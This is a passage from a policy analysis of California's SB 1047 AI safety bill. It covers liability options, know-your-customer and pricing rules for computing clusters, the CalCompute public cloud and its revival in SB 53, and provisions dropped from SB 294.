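- It covered reports to the attorney general but not to the Frontier Model Division, the office that would have known most about the subject.
- It applied only to breaches of the safety duties, so an engineer who thought a model was dangerous but that the company had followed the rules had no protection under it.

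The power to publish complaints could also have discouraged some employees from making them. The text did not require the attorney general to remove the employee's name, and colleagues on a small team might have worked out who had complained even without the name.

### Other kinds of liability

The sponsors discussed letting individuals sue under the bill, which lawyers call a private right of action, but left it out. Victims could then have decided for themselves whether to go to court, even if an attorney general lacked the staff or political will to take on a large company. But many violations of SB 1047, such as failing to update a safety protocol, would have had no victim, so private suits would have added little to the enforcement of duties that applied before any harm. A right to sue would also have given the industry another reason to fight the bill.

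Another option was strict liability, which applies regardless of fault. Its main advantage is that the state does not have to decide what a safe developer does. If a model has a 1 percent chance of enabling $500 million of damage, the developer faces an expected cost of $5 million, so it has a reason to spend up to that amount to remove the danger. The incentive weakens when the harm exceeds what the company can pay. A developer with $50 million in assets can lose only that much, so its expected cost from the same risk is $500,000, and it has little reason to spend more than that on prevention. SB 1047 was about very large harms, which are the most likely to exceed a developer's assets.

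The February text of SB 1047 required reasonable safeguards and reasonable assurance, and a company that had met its duties owed no penalty if a disaster happened anyway. CalChamber's *Artificial Intelligence* describes the bill as an attempt to make developers "guarantee that their models would never result in certain harms", but that would be close to strict liability, which the February text did not impose.

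A licensing agency would have done the most to prevent harm, because officials could have refused permission before a company built a dangerous model. Companies would also have known whether they were allowed to proceed. But California had no such agency, and it would have needed experts able to judge test results that the developers found ambiguous. A slow or timid agency could have delayed harmless models for months. Licensing could also have favoured large companies over new ones, a danger Chamber of Progress saw even in the weaker system.

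Finally, the Legislature could have done nothing and relied on negligence law. California's Civil Code already makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, and that covers AI companies. Negligence law needs no new office, and courts can adapt it to technology that legislators did not foresee. But it generally provides a remedy only after someone is hurt. A victim would also have to show what ordinary care means in training a frontier model, which only a few companies have done. And the victim would have to show that the developer's carelessness, not just a criminal's act, caused the injury.

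Wiener's February text left all other legal duties in force, so a victim could still have sued a developer for negligence. The Division was also to propose model jury instructions, the standard explanations that judges give to jurors, for lawsuits by people injured by a hazardous capability. Jurors might have had to consider how rigorous the developer's safety protocol was, how it compared with those of similar companies, whether the developer had followed it, and how carefully the developer had investigated the risks. The written protocol would then have become central evidence in private lawsuits.

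California courts can also presume negligence when a defendant has broken a safety law and caused the kind of injury the law was meant to prevent. The February text did not rule this out, so victims might have gained much of the benefit of a private right of action without the bill creating one. They would still have had to prove that the violation caused their injury.

### The missing malicious user

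The February text kept almost nothing of SB 294's idea that malicious users and those who supplied them with AI might share liability. The new chapter placed no duties on users, so the attorney general could not have sued a malicious user under it, and its joint liability clause would have made a developer share liability only with other companies that had broken the same rules. The text mentions users mainly where it requires developers of uncleared models to be able, as far as reasonably possible, to trace a critical harm to the person responsible.

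Suppose a criminal attacks a hospital's computers using a start-up's chatbot that runs on Larkspur's model. Under the idea in SB 294, the hospital might have had a claim against the criminal, the start-up and Larkspur, depending on what each could foresee. Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have sued Larkspur if it had broken its duties, and the hospital could have received damages through that suit. The start-up would probably have had no safety duties, and the hospital's claims against it and the criminal would have rested on existing law.

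Wiener's choice made the bill easier to enforce. The state can identify a handful of developers in advance and penalise them before anyone is hurt, whereas liability shared with a criminal usually falls on whichever company has money. Developers resented having so much of the responsibility placed on them. In a letter to Wiener on June 25, 2024, reported by GovTech, Meta's chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, objected that the bill put "disproportionate obligations on model developers" for things they could not control. He wanted liability to reflect the different roles of developers, the companies that build products on their models, and the people who use them. SB 294's wording was closer to what he wanted than SB 1047's, but Meta might not have liked it any better, since a company that lets anyone download its models also makes them available to malicious users.

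## Cloud customers, prices, CalCompute and what was left out

Under the February text, companies renting out enough computing power to train a covered model would have had to check who their customers were. Both they and developers would have had to publish their prices. Wiener also proposed CalCompute, a public computing cluster, and an advisory committee on open-source AI.

### Know Your Customer rules for computing clusters

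In SB 294, Wiener had asked only that cloud vendors adopt "prudent" customer checks. SB 1047, as the California Legislature printed it on February 7, spelled out the checks and applied them to any person who operates a "computing cluster". It defined a cluster as a set of machines "transitively connected by data center networking of over 100 ...", with a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 operations per second for training AI. "Transitively" means that each machine can reach every other one, if necessary through machines in between. The networking matters because developers split a large model across thousands of chips, which have to exchange results constantly during training.

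At 10^20 operations per second, 10^26 operations take 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days. Real training runs fall well short of the hardware's theoretical maximum speed, and at a third of it the same job would take about five weeks. If each chip performs 10^15 operations per second, a cluster needs 100,000 chips to reach 10^20 operations per second.

This threshold is too high for its purpose. A cluster with 10,000 of the same chips could train a covered model in 116 days at full speed, and its operator would have had no duty to check customers. SB 294's wording would have included this cluster, because it covered services "powerful enough to be used in the development of the most advanced models".

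The definition also has two errors. It gives network speed in gigabits, which measure an amount of data, instead of gigabits per second. It also describes a cluster with a capacity "of 10^20", which, read literally, excludes one with a capacity of 3 × 10^20. The drafters seem to have adapted the definition from Biden's executive order, which gave the speed correctly but also lacked the words "at least". Wiener had corrected both errors by March 20, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee.

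The duties began when a customer used computing resources "sufficient to train a covered model". A customer could have avoided triggering them by splitting the work between two operators. The similar-performance test would also have lowered the threshold every year. If the computation needed to match the 2024 standard halved annually, it would be about 1.6 × 10^24 operations in 2030. A cluster of the defined size could do that in a little over four hours, so operators would have had to check customers who rented one for an afternoon.

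For each such customer, the operator had to collect:

- the customer's identity and business purpose;
- the means and source of payment, including any bank, card or cryptocurrency wallet;
- the email address and telephone details used to verify the customer's identity;
- the internet addresses that the customer connected from, with the date and time of each access.

It had to validate this information every year, keep records of its actions for seven years, and give them to the Frontier Model Division or the attorney general on request. Wiener told the committee that the checks would help prevent dangerous misuse by "malicious actors and geopolitical adversaries".

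They would have done this only indirectly. Banks have to report suspicious transactions, but a cluster operator would not have had to report a suspicious customer or turn one away. The state would have needed a reason to ask for the records, so it might still not have learned of a new model until the developer announced it. A foreign government could also have rented the machines through a respectable company with a genuine bank account. The records would have been more useful after an incident, when investigators wanted to know who had trained a model.

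The operator also had to assess whether the customer intended to use the cluster to "deploy" a covered model. Deploying a model usually means running it for users after training, so a developer that planned to train on the cluster and run the model elsewhere could truthfully have denied that intention. The drafters may have meant "train", but the word was still "deploy" in the March 20 version.

Finally, the operator had to be able to carry out a full shutdown promptly "in the event of an emergency". The text does not define an emergency or say who could order the shutdown. It would most likely have been the governor, because the Division was to issue guidance on which AI events might justify a state of emergency and what the governor could order in response. The ability to shut down would have been a useful backup if a developer had refused to act or lost control of its systems. It would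 seldom have stopped someone running a stolen model on rented chips, because running a model takes far less computing than training it and the customer might never have used enough for the duties to apply.

### Published prices

SB 294 contained nothing about prices. The February text of SB 1047 required cluster operators, and developers that sold access to a covered model, to publish a "transparent, uniform" price schedule. It barred both from "unlawful discrimination or noncompetitive activity" when setting prices or deciding who got access.

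The schedule applied to "a given level of quality and quantity", so a cloud company could still have offered bulk discounts. But two customers who placed the same order would have paid the same price. A cloud company that owned part of a chatbot start-up, for example, could not have sold it computing power at 40 percent below the price it charged a rival for the same order.

The rules addressed a concern of Economic Security California Action, which argued in its letter to the committee that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to both cloud computing and large models. The group said the three companies also had interests in their suppliers and in businesses that used their services, so they could favour some competitors with better prices. Wiener likewise told the committee that he wanted small developers to have the same opportunities as larger ones.

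The drafting was careless. The rule for developers applied only to those that sold access, but the rule for clusters had no such limit, so a laboratory that built a cluster for its own use would, read literally, have had to publish a price for something it didn't sell. The cluster rule also refers to "the developer's terms of service" where it must mean the operator's, which suggests someone copied the first rule and did not finish adapting it.

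A uniform price would also have stopped a cloud company from giving a university free computing time, the kind of access Wiener wanted to encourage. By March 20 he had added an exception that let cluster operators offer free or discounted access to public bodies, academic institutions and noncommercial researchers. The committee's summary mentions no similar exception for developers that gave researchers free use of a model.

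The rules also probably would not have lowered prices. "Unlawful discrimination" is already unlawful, so the ban mainly gave the attorney general another way to sue. The bill does not define "noncompetitive activity." In a market with three large sellers, public price lists help each seller match what the others charge, which can keep prices high. The strongest part of the proposal was the equal treatment of customers placing the same order, which would have helped start-ups even if overall prices had stayed the same.

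### The open-source committee

The Frontier Model Division was to appoint an advisory committee for open-source AI. The committee would write guidelines for evaluating open-source models that had no hazardous capabilities. It would also advise on incentives, including tax credits, for developers of open-source models that were not covered models, and on future policy and legislation affecting open-source development.

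Senator Wiener's office described the committee as a council that would "advocate for and support" safe open-source development, which is more than the text provides. The first two tasks concern models that the bill hardly affected. A company hoping to publish a covered model that it could not clear had the most to lose, and the committee could have helped it only by advising on a later law. The text also doesn't specify how many members the committee would have or require any of them to be open-source developers.

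The record does not show who asked for the committee. Neither the endorsements the office published at the launch nor Wiener's and Calvin's accounts of the drafting mention it.

### CalCompute before the February text

The printed text of SB 294 called CalCompute "a state-level version of a national research cloud". Senator Wiener's office had named Stanford's National Research Cloud proposal as the model. That proposal was meant to give academics the computing power and data that only large companies could afford.

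The judiciary committee illustrated the gap between industry and academia with figures from the Washington Post. Meta aimed to acquire 350,000 specialised AI chips, while Stanford's Natural Language Processing Group had 68. In 2022 companies produced 32 significant machine-learning models and academics produced three. Nearly 70 percent of people with AI doctorates went into industry, compared with 21 percent two decades earlier. Fei-Fei Li, co-director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, told the newspaper that the public sector was "significantly lagging" and that profit drove industry's work.

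Buying chips solves only part of the problem, because a university with a large cluster still has to compete with corporate salaries for people who know how to use it. The February text partly addressed this by providing for CalCompute staff to run the platform and train its users.

### Who would build it, and for what

The February text put the California Department of Technology in charge of CalCompute. The department was to hire consultants, including representatives of national laboratories, public universities and "relevant professional associations or private sector stakeholders", to create a "fully owned and hosted" cloud platform. The alternative, giving researchers vouchers for commercial services, would have been faster, but the money would have gone to the companies whose dominance the sponsors complained about.

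CalCompute's main purposes were research into the safe and secure deployment of large AI models and "equitable innovation". The consultants had to consider:

- the existing cloud market, including costs and the dominant providers, and how large CalCompute should be;
- the partnerships needed to build and maintain it;
- how to choose projects and what to give them;
- how to judge the possible harms of a project;
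- what computing power and expertise the state could call on in a disaster;
- the state's spending on training technology workers;
- whether CalCompute would help to keep such workers in public jobs.

The text did not specify CalCompute's size, cost, location or opening date. It also no longer built CalCompute on the public universities, which appeared only as a source of consultants and as places that train workers. Wiener and his office said that start-ups, researchers and community groups would be able to take part, but the operative text did not guarantee access to start-ups. The consultants would have decided how to choose the projects.

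### Why a safety bill carried it

Wiener's stated reason was that wider participation would help align large AI systems with "the values and needs of California communities". A public cluster could also have helped safety more directly, although he didn't make much of this. SB 1047 required developers to describe their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and a research group with 68 chips would struggle to repeat tests on a frontier model. But even with a public cluster, researchers would have needed access to the model, and the bill gave them no right to it.

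CalCompute also let Wiener answer the charge that safety rules protect large companies, because it was meant to lower costs for everyone except the biggest developers, whose costs the bill raised. Teri Olle of Economic Security California told POLITICO that she hoped to preserve the "lore of the scrappy garage startup", and that with a public cloud a startup would not need a tech giant's approval. According to He's analysis for POLITICO, her group worked mostly on this part of the bill.

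The CalCompute concession made the bill more attractive, and not only to a sponsor whose main interest was economic power. Chamber of Progress, a trade association that objected to the bill's safety duties, commended CalCompute in its letter to the judiciary committee but still opposed the bill.

### An unfunded promise

The last clause of the CalCompute section made the whole section operative "only upon an appropriation in a budget act". If the Legislature had passed SB 1047 but never funded CalCompute, the state would have had no cluster, consultants or plan. Wiener's office said that the bill "invests in the future of California's AI industry", but the bill left that investment to a later budget decision.

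The clause had a practical use, because the cost of a computing cluster could have stopped the safety rules from passing. The Assembly Appropriations Committee had stopped Wiener's SB 238 the previous September because of its cost. A plan from New York that winter suggests how expensive a cluster might have been. Governor Kathy Hochul had proposed a public cloud for AI research with $275 million from the state and $125 million from colleges. At the price Wiener's office gave for a training run at the bill's threshold, that $400 million would have paid for only four runs. A cluster on that scale would have been valuable for research and testing, but it would not have let start-ups compete with the largest developers.

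KQED thought that Wiener, as the new chair of the Senate's budget committee, was arguably the legislator best able to pass an ambitious bill that was also well funded. However, the February text did not commit anyone to a sum.

The bill allowed private donations to CalCompute. The Future of Life Institute warned the judiciary committee that these would probably come from the large companies the bill regulated, and that a project dependent on them could end up serving their interests. The institute asked Wiener to limit donors' influence and to prefer public money. The danger was greater because the Department of Technology would have housed both CalCompute and the Frontier Model Division, so a developer could have given money to the same department that received its safety certificates. The committee also suggested stronger transparency rules to keep the industry from taking over CalCompute.

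### CalCompute in SB 53 and since

Newsom's veto ended this version of CalCompute in September 2024. *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, described what the state had lost as "low cost access to compute" for researchers and start-ups.

Wiener revived it in SB 53 with a different structure. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) describes the final version, which the table compares with the earlier ones.

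| | SB 294, September 2023 | SB 1047, February 2024 | SB 53, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who plans it | Academics, policymakers and industry experts | Consultants to the Department of Technology | A consortium of 14 members in the Government Operations Agency |
| Where it goes | Public universities and community colleges | Not specified | The University of California, if possible |
| Money | Not mentioned | Needs an appropriation; private donations allowed | Needs an appropriation; the university may take private donations |
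| First result | None specified | Annual reports | A plan, due by January 1, 2027 |

SB 53 gives universities and national laboratories four seats on the CalCompute consortium, technology experts four, labour organisations three, and groups such as ethicists and consumer advocates three. It also moves CalCompute closer to the universities, as SB 294 had intended, and away from the department that would have regulated its donors under SB 1047.

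For now, however, the law only requires the consortium to produce a framework for creating CalCompute, and even that depends on an appropriation. This process may lead to a public option for cloud computing, but the law did not establish one. The Economic Security Project's *Governor Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing California as Global Leader* (2025), published the day Newsom signed the bill, announced that the bill "creates CalCompute" and establishes a public option.

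It is unclear whether the Legislature has since funded the consortium. Echelman (2026), in *Why California’s universities are setting up their own AI data centers*, reported that some California colleges were setting up their own data centres and designing AI products to rival ChatGPT. The community colleges and the University of California were discussing an expansion of these efforts while continuing to work with commercial providers. Such projects could become the basis of CalCompute, or they could weaken the argument for a single state cluster.

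The Assembly committee's analysis of SB 53 does not list the customer checks, the pricing rules or the open-source committee among the bill's provisions.

### What SB 294 proposed and SB 1047 dropped

The February text has almost nothing on inequality and "painful workforce dislocation", the subject of Wiener's fourth aim in SB 294. It has no provision for workers who lose their jobs, and no tax, fund, training scheme or study of job losses. The closest it comes is CalCompute's planning list, which required consultants to look at the state's investment in technology workers and how to keep them in public employment. AI companies want those workers' skills, whereas SB 294 had been concerned with people whose work AI might replace. The pricing rules and CalCompute might have spread some of the benefits of AI, but mainly to start-ups and researchers.

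Wiener gave no specific reason for the omission. His office said only that the bill "won't address all of AI's risks and harms". Calvin, the sponsor's lawyer, thought the future of work was important but wanted other bills to deal with it. That is the closest to an explanation on record, and it is reasonable, since a law about job losses would have needed different experts, agencies and committees. But a union would have found little about jobs in the February text, and the judiciary committee's list of supporters contains only one recognisable union, the state's District Council of Iron Workers.

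The February text's list of hazardous capabilities also omits propaganda and social engineering, which Wiener had named in the findings of SB 294. A propaganda campaign would have counted only if it posed a threat "of comparable severity" to the listed harms. Other legislators introduced three bills on AI-generated election misinformation in March 2024.

It is harder to explain why Wiener dropped SB 294's proposal that companies keep data for investigators. Such a rule would have fitted easily into a bill about severe harm, and it is more specific than most of the duties he included. The developer of an uncleared model would probably have needed to keep logs to meet its duty to make harm traceable, but the February text does not mention them.

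A developer that had cleared its model would not have had even this duty. Suppose Larkspur clears its model and deletes its records of user conversations after 30 days. Six months later, investigators suspect that someone used the model to plan an attack on a water system. Larkspur would have had no records to show them, and deleting the records would not have broken the law. The seven-year rule for cluster operators would not have helped, because it covered who had rented the machines, not what anyone had asked a model to do.

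One argument against a retention rule is that stored conversations can contain medical, legal and commercial secrets, and keeping them longer gives thieves more to steal. Neither Wiener nor the sponsors gave this or any other reason for leaving the rule out. SB 53 has a different kind of retention rule, which requires a developer that redacts its published safety documents to keep the full versions for five years.
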